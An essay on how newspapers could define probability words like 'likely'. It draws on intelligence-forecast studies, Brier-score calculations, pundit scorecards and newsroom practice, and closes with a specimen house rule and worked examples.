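A hit rate also requires somebody to decide whether each event happened. "The bill is likely to pass" has no deadline, so the reporter can keep defending it while the bill is pending. "Relations between the two countries are likely to worsen" has no clear outcome, so two diplomats could disagree years later about whether it came true.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives an idea of how many predictions a scorer loses this way. It covers about six years of reports from the Canadian division, whose director, Alan Barnes, had introduced the fixed vocabulary and was already tracking outcomes.

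| What the reports contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Judgements of all kinds | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts worded precisely enough for a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a number and a clear outcome | 1,562 |

A third of the unconditional forecasts had to be left out of the scoring, even in a division whose director wanted to score them. In 372 cases the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to be given a number. In another 381 the wording didn't make clear what would count as the event happening. A scale can help with the first problem, but writers would still have to define the outcome they are predicting.

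Conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely", made up another 15% of the judgements. They are hard to score because they can't be tested if X doesn't happen. People could also disagree about outcomes. The study's two outside experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged. A follow-up by Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code only 2,013.

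Outsiders who put numbers on vague wording afterwards tend to read their own opinions into it. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probability each report implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts of the same events.

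The remedy is to decide before the event what would make the prediction correct. The Future Perfect team at the news site Vox publishes forecasts each January for the coming year and grades them in December. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (Walsh and Matthews, 2025) shows how much the grades depend on the exact wording of these tests. One forecast gave a 30% chance that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, would be repealed. "Repeal" required at least three of five listed changes, and Congress made only two. Another forecast, about whether Donald Trump and Elon Musk would still be friends at the end of the year, counted the friendship as over once either had clearly disparaged the other in public three times. Without such tests, the forecaster could have argued for either answer.

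### What a band costs

A newspaper that prints "likely" when its reporter thinks the probability is 58% discards information. The Brier score can measure the loss. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the true probability of an event is *p*, and a reader who sees "likely" takes it to mean the middle of the band, *m*. With probability *p* the event happens and the reader scores (1 − *m*)². Otherwise the reader scores *m*². The expected score is

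*p*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *p*)*m*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)²

Even a reader who knew the true probability would pay the first term, *p*(1 − *p*), because the event itself is uncertain. The second term, (*m* − *p*)², is the cost of the band. The middle of 55–80% is 67.5%, so for a rate cut with a 58% chance the sum is

0.58 × 0.42 + (0.675 − 0.58)² = 0.2436 + 0.0090 = 0.2526

The band makes the reader's expected score about 4% worse. The table compares this with the effect of other assumptions a reader might make about the same rate cut.

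| What the reader assumes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 58%, the reporter's estimate | 0.244 |
| 50%, having ignored the article | 0.250 |
| 67.5%, the middle of the band | 0.253 |
| 86%, one reader's idea of "likely" | 0.322 |
| 100%, having read that the bank "will" cut rates | 0.420 |

A reader who assumes the middle of the band does slightly worse than one who ignores the article and assumes 50%, but only when the event's chance is near the bottom of the band. For an event with a 78% chance, the middle of the band scores 0.183, which is better than the 0.250 for assuming 50%. If a newspaper's "likely" events are spread evenly from 55% to 80%, using the middle of the band instead of each event's exact chance worsens the average score by the square of the band's width divided by 12, which is 0.005.

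Leaving the word undefined can cause a much larger loss. In the Dutch survey, one participant in twenty thought "probable" meant 86% or higher. A reader like that loses 0.078 on the rate cut, nearly nine times the loss from the band. Not every reader will accept the newspaper's definition, so a scale would recover only part of that loss.

Treverton tried an experiment that is relevant to the last row. For one public report on long-term trends, he banned "probably" and told his staff to write "will" for anything likely and "won't" for anything unlikely, because he wanted mistakes to be visible. The rule would make them visible, but it would also badly mislead a reader who believed "will" about an event with a 58% chance.

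### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues measured the same loss on real forecasts. Their data came from a tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Altogether, 1,832 people gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a band and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

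| Forecasters | American intelligence bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants in each year. Much of their average losses came from a few questions on which they had been almost perfect, and the median loss with the American bands was only 1.7%.

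Friedman and colleagues treat these results as a case for numbers, and the losses are real, but an editor could fairly read the first row as a case for a scale. Most forecasters lost less than 1% from rounding to the seven American bands, but 31% from rounding to two, roughly "probably" and "probably not". A newspaper that now writes "is expected to" for everything above 50% would get most of the available gain from moving to seven defined words, and little more from then moving to exact percentages.

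The superforecasters' row also suggests that a scale needs a separate term for near-certainties when the people using it are nearly always right about them. Seven equal bands reduced the superforecasters' accuracy far more than the seven American ones did, because equal bands group everything above 86% together, while the American scale keeps a separate band for 95–99%.

The tournament was easier for forecasters than a newsroom would be. Its questions had clear outcomes, and participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. They also started with a number, while a reporter who has thought only "quite likely, I suppose" has no more precise estimate to lose.

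### How accurate were the Canadians?

After exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts written by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts could choose from nine values between 0% and 100%, with "very unlikely" standing for 10% and "almost certain" for 90%.

The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' score was about 69% lower. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes had left out vague and ambiguous forecasts, but this doesn't explain the low score. Including the "coulds" and "mights" as 50% forecasts raised it only to 0.097, and adding the forecasts with unclear outcomes to the original set gave 0.090.

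The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the forecasts afterwards by changing every 60% to 75%, every 75% to 90% and every 90% to certainty, with similar changes below 50%. This cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Events that the analysts put at 75%, which is "likely" on the American scale, had been happening about as often as "very likely" events should.

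A newspaper that found such a pattern could tell its reporters to use stronger words. It would have to tell its readers too, because Mandel and Barnes point out that regular readers may already have learned to correct for a cautious source, and they would then be adjusting forecasts that the newspaper had already corrected. Mandel and Barnes also warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

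The study had no comparison group of analysts who wrote without a fixed vocabulary, so we can't tell whether the vocabulary made anyone more accurate. But without the vocabulary, nobody would have known that the analysts were good, or that they were too cautious. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that few intelligence organisations track their accuracy, so most still don't know how good or how cautious their analysts are.

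### Scoring pundits

There is less data on journalists' predictions. Tetlock's collection of expert forecasts is the largest, with 82,361 predictions from 284 people, but he asked them for those predictions. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College in New York instead scored 472 predictions that 26 American columnists, politicians and officials had chosen to make in public during the sixteen months around the 2008 election.

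The speakers had no shared scale, so the students had to write a dictionary that graded predictive language from 1 (no chance) to 5 (certain), with 3 for a hedge. A prediction that leaned the right way earned a point, one that leaned the wrong way lost a point, and a hedge counted as zero. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, the *New York Times* economist, had 15 right, one wrong and one hedge, for a score of (15 − 1) / 17 × 10, or 8.2. Six of the 26 speakers did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 were not significantly different from one.

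A coin is a poor standard, however, because some predictions are easy. Maureen Dowd of the same paper predicted that a huge number of American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time, which took little foresight. The method is also unfair to columnists who are honestly uncertain. If a columnist gave every event a 60% chance and 60% of them happened, the columnist would be perfectly calibrated but would score only 2 out of 10, which the students classed as "bad". The students could hardly have scored the predictions better, because they didn't know what probabilities the columnists had in mind.

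Twenty articles by the columnist Kathleen Parker yielded only six testable predictions. At that rate, she would need to write almost a thousand articles to make 290 predictions with the word "likely", even if she used it in every prediction. A newspaper that wanted useful scores would have to combine predictions from many writers.

Other published scorecards have the same gap. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* graded 5,807 forecasts from the technology forum Hacker News and found that 41% had clearly come true. Hit rates of 48% and 41% would be impressive if the events had seemed unlikely but poor if they had seemed nearly certain, and the totals don't show which was the case.

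### Eighty per cent, fifty times

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the political newsletter Slow Boring, made 50 predictions for 2025 and gave each an 80% chance. *What I got wrong in 2025* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that 34 or 35 came true, depending on who is judging. He was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would expect 40. If the predictions were independent, such a forecaster would get 35 or fewer right about 6% of the time, and 34 or fewer about 3% of the time.

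Scoring his predictions also showed that he had been overconfident mainly about foreign elections. Only four of his ten predictions about them came true, compared with 30 or 31 of the other 40, which is close to the 80% he had claimed. Another prediction failed because he mistakenly expected Democrats to gain state Senate seats in Virginia and New Jersey in a year when neither state held regular elections for its Senate.

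If Yglesias had written "likely (55–80%)" instead of "80%", his hit rate of 68% or 70% would have fallen in the middle of the band, and he would have had no reason to think he was overconfident. Because a band this wide can hide such errors, a newspaper that wants to learn from its mistakes should also record the writer's exact number, as the Canadian division did, even if it prints only the word.

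A newspaper that gives its predictions numbers must also use those numbers to score them. Vox's forecasts for 2025 all had percentages, but Walsh and Matthews counted a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, which gave 19 right, four wrong and two undecided. Vox gave a 5% chance that Trump would dissolve the Department of Education and a 40% chance that he and Musk would stay friends. Neither happened, so each forecast counted equally as correct, although their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.0025 and 0.16.

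Brier scores have a weakness too, because they depend on how hard the questions are. The blogger at Entropic Thoughts scored 0.12 in a contest that used Vox's 2025 questions and 0.21 in another contest that year, and thought many of the Vox questions were significantly easier. Two newspapers could compare their scores fairly only if they had predicted the same events.

### A guess with a definition

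Kent's "poets" complained that fixed meanings give language a bogus precision, and they may be right about any single prediction. A reporter needs no more knowledge to print "likely (55–80%)" than to print "likely", though the range looks more scientific. A percentage also looks more scientific, but Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*, an account of an open forecasting contest, found that answering 50% to every question would have slightly beaten the average score.

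But we know how well the contestants predicted only because they gave numbers and somebody scored them. A guess in undefined words can pass for expertise indefinitely. The objection does apply to a newspaper that prints numerical ranges but never checks its predictions against what happened, because it would appear to have a track record that it doesn't have.

People don't seem to need mathematical expertise to make fine distinctions between probabilities. Once Friedman and colleagues allowed for forecasting skill, neither education nor scores on a test of numerical ability predicted whose forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded. An hour's training in probability, working in a group and answering more questions all predicted larger losses. The effect of answering more questions is partly statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in people who make more forecasts.

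### The safest word

If editors start scoring predictions, reporters may call everything a "roughly even chance". A reporter who did this would be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happened, but wouldn't tell readers which events were more likely. Hit rates can't reveal this problem, but the Brier score can, because the reporter would score 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

The Canadian analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes would have expected many in that range if the analysts had cared only about playing safe. The analysts were still somewhat cautious. They chose milder words than the evidence supported, and did so more on questions that mattered more to the government. Newspaper readers could accept that kind of caution, because a newspaper whose "likely" events happen 85% of the time has understated what it knows, which is better than overstating it.

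I worry more about two other ways reporters can avoid being proved wrong than about their using the middle of the scale. They can go back to "could", which has no numerical range, as the Canadians did in about one unconditional forecast in six, or they can predict only what everybody already expects. An editor can forbid "could" in forecasts. To discourage safe predictions, the scorer can compare each one with the base rate or with what other forecasters thought at the time, and give little credit if it matches.

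### Reporters are not intelligence analysts

The Canadian analysts were specialists, normally with postgraduate degrees, and some had lived in the countries they wrote about. A manager reviewed every forecast, and colleagues often commented on it. The superforecasters were given that title because their earlier forecasts had been accurate. A general reporter with two hours to file has little comparable expertise, review or forecasting record, so a newspaper shouldn't expect a Brier score of 0.074.

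Feedback is a weaker explanation for why these people did well. Mandel and Barnes say the analysts they studied got no systematic feedback on how their forecasts turned out. They suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials, which is somewhat like facing an editor. In the tournament, even untrained volunteers working alone scored 0.189, clearly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Trained volunteers in groups scored 0.136.

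Those volunteers could revise a forecast until the question closed, which a reporter can't do once an article is printed. They had also signed up to make predictions, whereas most reporters took the job to find out what has happened.

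## Could a newsroom apply such a rule in daily work?

Most of the probability words in a newspaper come from its sources. A minister calls a bill "likely" to pass, or a bank expects house prices to fall, and the reporter repeats it. Journalists who covered the IPCC's 2013 report nearly always quoted or attributed its phrase "extremely likely". A newspaper can define only the words it chooses itself, so someone has to check whether a word is the paper's or a source's before an editor can apply a scale to it.

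### Whose "likely" is it?

When quoting someone who says "likely", a newspaper should print the word without adding a number. A minister who says it isn't using the newspaper's scale, so printing "likely (55–80%)" would attribute a figure to the minister that the minister never gave. A house rule can still require the reporter to ask, "What percentage would you put on that?" If the minister refuses to answer, the reporter can say so. Reuters' *Standards & Values* already tells journalists to be explicit about what they don't know. If the minister does give a figure, it may be meant to win over wavering colleagues, so the reporter should attribute it as carefully as any other political claim.

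Paraphrase is harder, because the reporter supplies the word. Suppose an official says, "We're pretty confident we have the votes," and the reporter writes that officials think the bill is likely to pass. If the newspaper has defined "likely" as 55–80%, readers will conclude that officials give the bill roughly a two-in-three chance, though the official may have meant 90%. Changing the word to "very likely" is no safer, because the reporter would be guessing. The reporter should keep the official's wording or ask for a number, or could read out the newspaper's definition and ask whether it fits. Checking the definition takes a few seconds on the phone, and afterwards the word means the same thing to the official, the reporter and any reader who sees the definition.

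Reporters also write "is expected to" without saying who expects it. A house rule could require them to say who does. If only the reporter expects it, the sentence is the reporter's own forecast.

Some sources have published their own scales. The IPCC's "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, which could be "likely", "very likely" or "almost certain" on a scale like the American one. No single word from the newspaper's scale can replace it, so the reporter has to keep the IPCC's word and print the IPCC's definition.

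A newspaper that reports a statistical model's probability has to decide whether to endorse it. Micah Cohen, then managing editor of FiveThirtyEight, described the site's practice in CJR's *Predictive journalism* (2022), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center. When a project relied on one or two outside models, his staff checked the methods. When it collected fifteen forecasts, they checked only whether each forecaster was worth listening to. A newspaper that has checked only the forecaster should attribute the number to that forecaster and not present it as its own.

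The scale applies in full only to the journalist's own judgement, which appears in analysis, columns, newsletters and many headlines. Journalists often write about the future. In a 2012 study of *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, cited by CJR, more than a quarter of news items referred to the period from about two days to six months ahead. Many of those items must have quoted other people's forecasts, so the figure doesn't measure how often journalists made their own.

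### What the existing guidance asks for

Some journalists would prefer reporters to make no forecasts at all. In *Why reporters shouldn't make predictions*, written for the Thomson Foundation, which trains journalists, MacAskill argues that reporters should leave predictions to the people they quote. Reporters depend on their credibility, and readers remember failed predictions far better than correct ones. MacAskill had confidently told friends and colleagues that Americans would not elect Donald Trump, and was glad never to have written it.

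This advice protects reporters more than readers. A reporter who privately thinks a candidate can't win may write about that candidate differently, and readers then pick up the forecast without being able to check it.

The Associated Press has a similar rule for election nights. AP's *Understanding the election* describes its race calls as declarations, not predictions, and rules out "apparent" or "likely" winners. AP calls a race when its staff conclude that the trailing candidate will not catch up. In effect, its scale has only the word "won", with no term for any lower probability.

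*The New York Times* takes a different approach in its live election forecast, which uses the labels "very likely", "likely", "leaning" and "tossup". By 6am on the day after the 2020 election, it listed Joe Biden as "very likely" to win Georgia, according to CJR. The AP took more than two weeks to call the state for him. Readers of the *Times* therefore had useful information that the AP could not publish under its rule. But the AP has good reason to be strict, since wrongly declaring a president would do far more harm than wrongly calling somebody the "very likely" winner.

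The Tow Center's 2022 report contains the most detailed advice on forecasts in the news. It draws on interviews and on 81 pieces of journalism that used computer models, from 17 outlets. It recommends that any display with words like "likely" or "uncertain" define them precisely, but it proposes no definitions of its own.

The report also suggests that forecasters publish a guide for other journalists, called "How to write about this prediction". Elliott Morris, who worked on *The Economist*'s election model, told the Tow Center that during a campaign there were probably hundreds of articles a day about such forecasts and polling averages. If most of those articles drop the uncertainty, careful wording in the original reaches few people. A newspaper with a scale could use one line in each forecast to ask anyone who repeats the word to repeat the number too.

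The report advises newsrooms not to predict events that depend on one person's decision, such as whether a dictator will invade a neighbour. This makes sense for a statistical model, which has few comparable invasions to learn from, but it seems too strict for a verbal scale. Intelligence analysts often have to judge such decisions, and the Canadian analysts' scores suggest that specialists can forecast political events well.

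In CJR's *The Ethics of Predictive Journalism* (2020), Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University imagined that predictive journalism might one day have a style guide. A May 2026 CJR article about betting markets repeated the Tow Center's advice on editing and explaining uncertainty, but still did not define words like "likely".

The political scientist Rachel Bitecofer announced that Trump "will lose" the 2020 election, although her own map gave the Democrats only 197 safe electoral votes of the 270 they needed. *The dos and don'ts of predictive journalism*, a guide for data journalists, recommends "will probably lose" instead. Trump did lose, but that doesn't show that Bitecofer had enough evidence to write "will". The guide's wording is better, but the guide doesn't define "probably".

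The advice closest to a fixed scale comes from fact-checkers. In *How to communicate uncertainty*, a briefing for Full Fact, Africa Check and Chequeado, Vicol (2020) recommends following a probability word with a numerical range. But the briefing's example, about when global warming will reach 1.5°C, gives only "66% chance" in the bracket after "likely". This presents the IPCC's minimum as an estimate, although a table earlier in the briefing gives the full range. If a specialist writing about uncertainty can make this mistake, reporters on deadline will make it too, so a house rule has to specify how to print another organisation's range.

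Statistical bodies focus mainly on published figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Approaches to presenting uncertainty in the statistical system* (2022) asks British statisticians to make clear that their figures are uncertain. The Government Analysis Function's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* gives them examples and some standard wording. Neither helps a political reporter decide when to write "likely".

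A more useful model is the British Polling Council's rule that its members, which are polling companies, include a standard statement of uncertainty with their polls. The statement is based on how the final polls had performed at every general election since 2001. In those polls, 90% of the estimates of a party's vote share were within four points of the result, and two-thirds were within two. The usual three-point margin for a poll of a thousand people covers only chance variation in who is sampled, while the new statement is meant to cover every source of error.

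Competing companies can agree on a standard sentence, each basing it on its own record. A newspaper that had scored its forecasts for several years could publish a similar sentence, such as "Of the events we have called likely, 72% happened."

### Editors only, a table or brackets?

A newspaper could start by using the rule internally, without announcing it to readers. Reporters would record a number for each forecast and choose the matching word, and the only change in print would be more consistent wording. Readers would gain little, because they would still interpret "likely" in their own way. But editors would find out in a few months whether their reporters could supply the numbers, at no risk to the newspaper's reputation.

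Few readers would open a separate page with a table of what the words mean, and someone who reaches an article from a search engine may not know the page exists. *The New York Times* had this problem with its 2020 election forecast. Its FAQ page explained that 70% does not mean 100%, and CJR asks why the newspaper didn't put such an important warning beside the forecast.

Numbers in brackets reach these readers and worked best in the experiments. They also take up little space. Changing "likely" to "likely (a 55–80% chance)" adds 18 characters, so five such additions would lengthen an article by 90 characters, or about fifteen words.

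Clutter is a more serious worry than length. Vicol asks whether many bracketed numbers would make readers close the article, and calls for field research. Two older studies in the briefing are discouraging. In one, 34 members of the public compared three versions of a summary of medical research. They preferred words with the numbers in a separate table, and found numbers in the text too complex. In the other, most of the 97 BBC audience members studied could cope with a few carefully presented numbers, but too many overwhelmed them. Both studies concerned numbers in general, and neither shows that one bracket per forecast is too many.

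An editor might save space by printing the bracket only the first time a word appears. This works if the bracket always gives the full band. If the reporter has narrowed the band, as in "likely (a 70–75% chance)", readers may wrongly apply that figure to the next "likely" event in the article. Printing the bracket once for each forecast is safer.

The newspaper could also limit the scale to forecasts and science. Forecasts can later be checked, and scientists often have a number already. A claim about the past, such as "The fire was probably started by a cigarette", may take an inquiry years to settle, or may never be settled. The drawback is that "likely" would have a definition on some pages and not on others, and with a table, readers would have to remember which. Printing the number in brackets avoids this, because readers can see which words the newspaper has defined.

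A small trial would be even easier. The economics desk could use the scale for interest-rate decisions, which happen several times a year and have clear outcomes.

Newsrooms can follow such rules under pressure if they write them in advance. Before the 2020 election, *The Washington Post* set conditions for publishing its live forecast of each state's result. For example, at least one county in the state had to have reported all its votes, and the model had to do well when tested on the previous five elections. Because of that test, the *Post* published no forecast for Nevada or Arizona, although its editors wanted forecasts for both. Lenny Bronner, who built the model, told the Tow Center that the criteria spared the staff ad hoc decisions on election night. But the *Post* needed these rules for only one model on one evening, and a newsroom would have to apply a verbal scale every day.

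### Agency copy and translation

Newspapers print many articles they did not write. An agency report with an undefined "likely" may appear beside a staff article in which the word means 55–80%. A sub-editor who changes the agency's word to fit the scale is guessing what the agency meant, as a reporter does when rewording a minister's statement. The newspaper should keep the agency's wording and add no bracket, so that readers can tell the word is undefined.

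A news agency could spread a scale much further than any newspaper could. The AP declared winners in more than 5,000 contested races in 2020, and WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, describes itself as one of thousands of outlets that rely on the AP's calls. The AP's wording spreads along with its calls. Michigan Public (2020) carried an explanation that NPR, the American public radio network, gives no "projections" because the AP does not. If the AP printed a number after every "likely" in its copy, readers of thousands of outlets would see it even if none of those outlets adopted a scale.

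Other publications may also reprint or translate the newspaper's articles. A range in brackets after the word is then carried over with the sentence, whereas a table of definitions stays on the newspaper's own website. This matters most in translation, because researchers have found that people attach different numbers, on average, to English probability words and their French, German and Chinese equivalents. The answers also varied much more in French and Chinese than in English. A translator may have no exact equivalent for "likely" but can copy "55–80%" unchanged.

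### Separate bands or nested ones?

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated which scale to use when one of them proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in writing for the public. The proposer argued that the IPCC had used defined terms for about thirty years on a very controversial subject, and that it would help if different fields used the same words. The proposer also thought nested bands suited discussions of risk, because researchers would more often want to say that a chance was at least 66% than that it was between 56% and 70%, and anyone who could be that precise could give a number.

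The main objection the proposer saw was that the field sometimes deals with probabilities too extreme for the IPCC's words. "Virtually certain" covers everything from 99% upwards, so readers can't tell whether it means 99% or 99.99%. The proposer suggested that numbers might be the best solution there too.

One person who replied mentioned the British yardstick, whose bands don't overlap, and another mentioned a list of separate, roughly equal bands that a blogger uses to label his essays. A third suggested dropping the table and putting a number after the word, as in "two tossed coins are likely (75%) to show fewer than two heads." The proposer agreed this was often better, and thought plain numbers were the best choice more often than not.

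The discussion began with a table and moved towards brackets and numbers. But the participants were used to thinking about probability, so their preferences are a poor guide to what newspaper readers want.

The argument for nested bands applies to some news, since a political reporter who has counted the votes may know the minimum chance that a bill will pass but not the maximum. However, nested bands can hide changes, which are what newspapers mostly report. If the bill's chance of passing rises from 70% on Monday to 95% on Friday, a newspaper using the IPCC's scale could correctly write "likely" on both days, whereas separate bands would require a different word on Friday.

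Separate bands can also exaggerate a change. A rise from 79% to 81% would turn "likely" into "very likely", and readers might think something important had happened. A number in brackets would show how small the rise was. Separate bands with brackets therefore suit news better, provided a reporter who knows only the minimum probability can print a wide range, such as "likely (a 70–100% chance)".

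### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration, and no newspaper uses it. Its bands follow the top half of the American scale. It has no words for chances below 45%, because readers take "unlikely" to mean a much smaller chance than it means on most official scales.

1. In the newspaper's own forecasts, say what has to happen and by when.
2. Write "almost certain" for a chance of 95% or more, "very likely" from 80%, "likely" from 55% and "about even" from 45%. Below that, give the number without a word.
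3. Put the chance in brackets the first time each forecast appears. Use the writer's own range if it is narrower than the band. If the writer knows only the minimum, choose the word for the minimum and print the range up to 100%.
4. Never change a source's probability word or add the newspaper's band to it. Ask the source for a number, and attribute it.
5. If the source has its own published scale, print the source's word with the source's band.
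6. Don't use "may", "might" or "could" for a forecast unless the article also gives the chance or explains that nobody has estimated it.
7. A headline may use a defined word without a bracket if the first sentence of the article gives the number.

The next table applies the rule to four invented sentences.

| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted minister | The justice minister said the bill was "likely" to pass by Easter. | The justice minister said the bill was "likely" to pass by Easter, but would not put a percentage on it. |
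| IPCC finding | Global warming is likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, UN scientists say. | If warming continues at its current rate, it is likely (a 66–100% chance) to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, according to the IPCC. |
| Analyst's forecast | House prices are likely to fall next year, according to a bank analyst. | A bank analyst sees an 85% chance that the average house price will be lower in December 2027 than in December 2026. |
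| "Could" headline | Rail strike could hit Christmas travel | Rail strike likely over Christmas |

The minister's sentence hardly changes, and the reader learns only that the minister would not give a number. That refusal may interest readers if the government has been boasting about its majority. Because so many probability words in the news are in quotations, an editor should not expect the rule to change the newspaper much.

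The IPCC sentence, which uses the finding from Vicol's example, grows from 14 words to 24. The bracket adds only three of the ten extra words. Most of the others restore the condition that warming continues at its current rate, which the first version left out. Without that condition, a reader might think the IPCC was predicting what governments would do.

For the house-price story, the reporter had to call the analyst back. By "likely", the analyst meant 85%, which is "very likely" on the newspaper's scale. If the reporter had just added the newspaper's range for "likely" to the analyst's forecast, the article would have given the probability as 55–80%, and the analyst could fairly have complained. During the call, the analyst also specified which prices the forecast covered and over what period, so readers will be able to check it a year later.

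The headline is the newspaper's own judgement, so someone on the staff has to estimate the chance. Suppose the transport correspondent puts it at about 70%. The new headline is five characters shorter than the old one. The article could begin, "Our transport correspondent thinks a rail strike is likely (a 65–75% chance) to go ahead between 23 and 27 December."

Writers have a good reason for using "could". Popular Science's *Hurricanes might be worsening, coffee could save your life* defends such words because they avoid making science sound more definite than it is. Deleting "could" from one of its examples, "Vampire bats could soon swarm the United States", would present a possibility as a fact. An editor who bans the word therefore has to offer an alternative. If the correspondent thought the strike had only a 20% chance of happening, or had no idea how likely it was, the headline could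 report what had already happened: "Rail union threatens Christmas strike".
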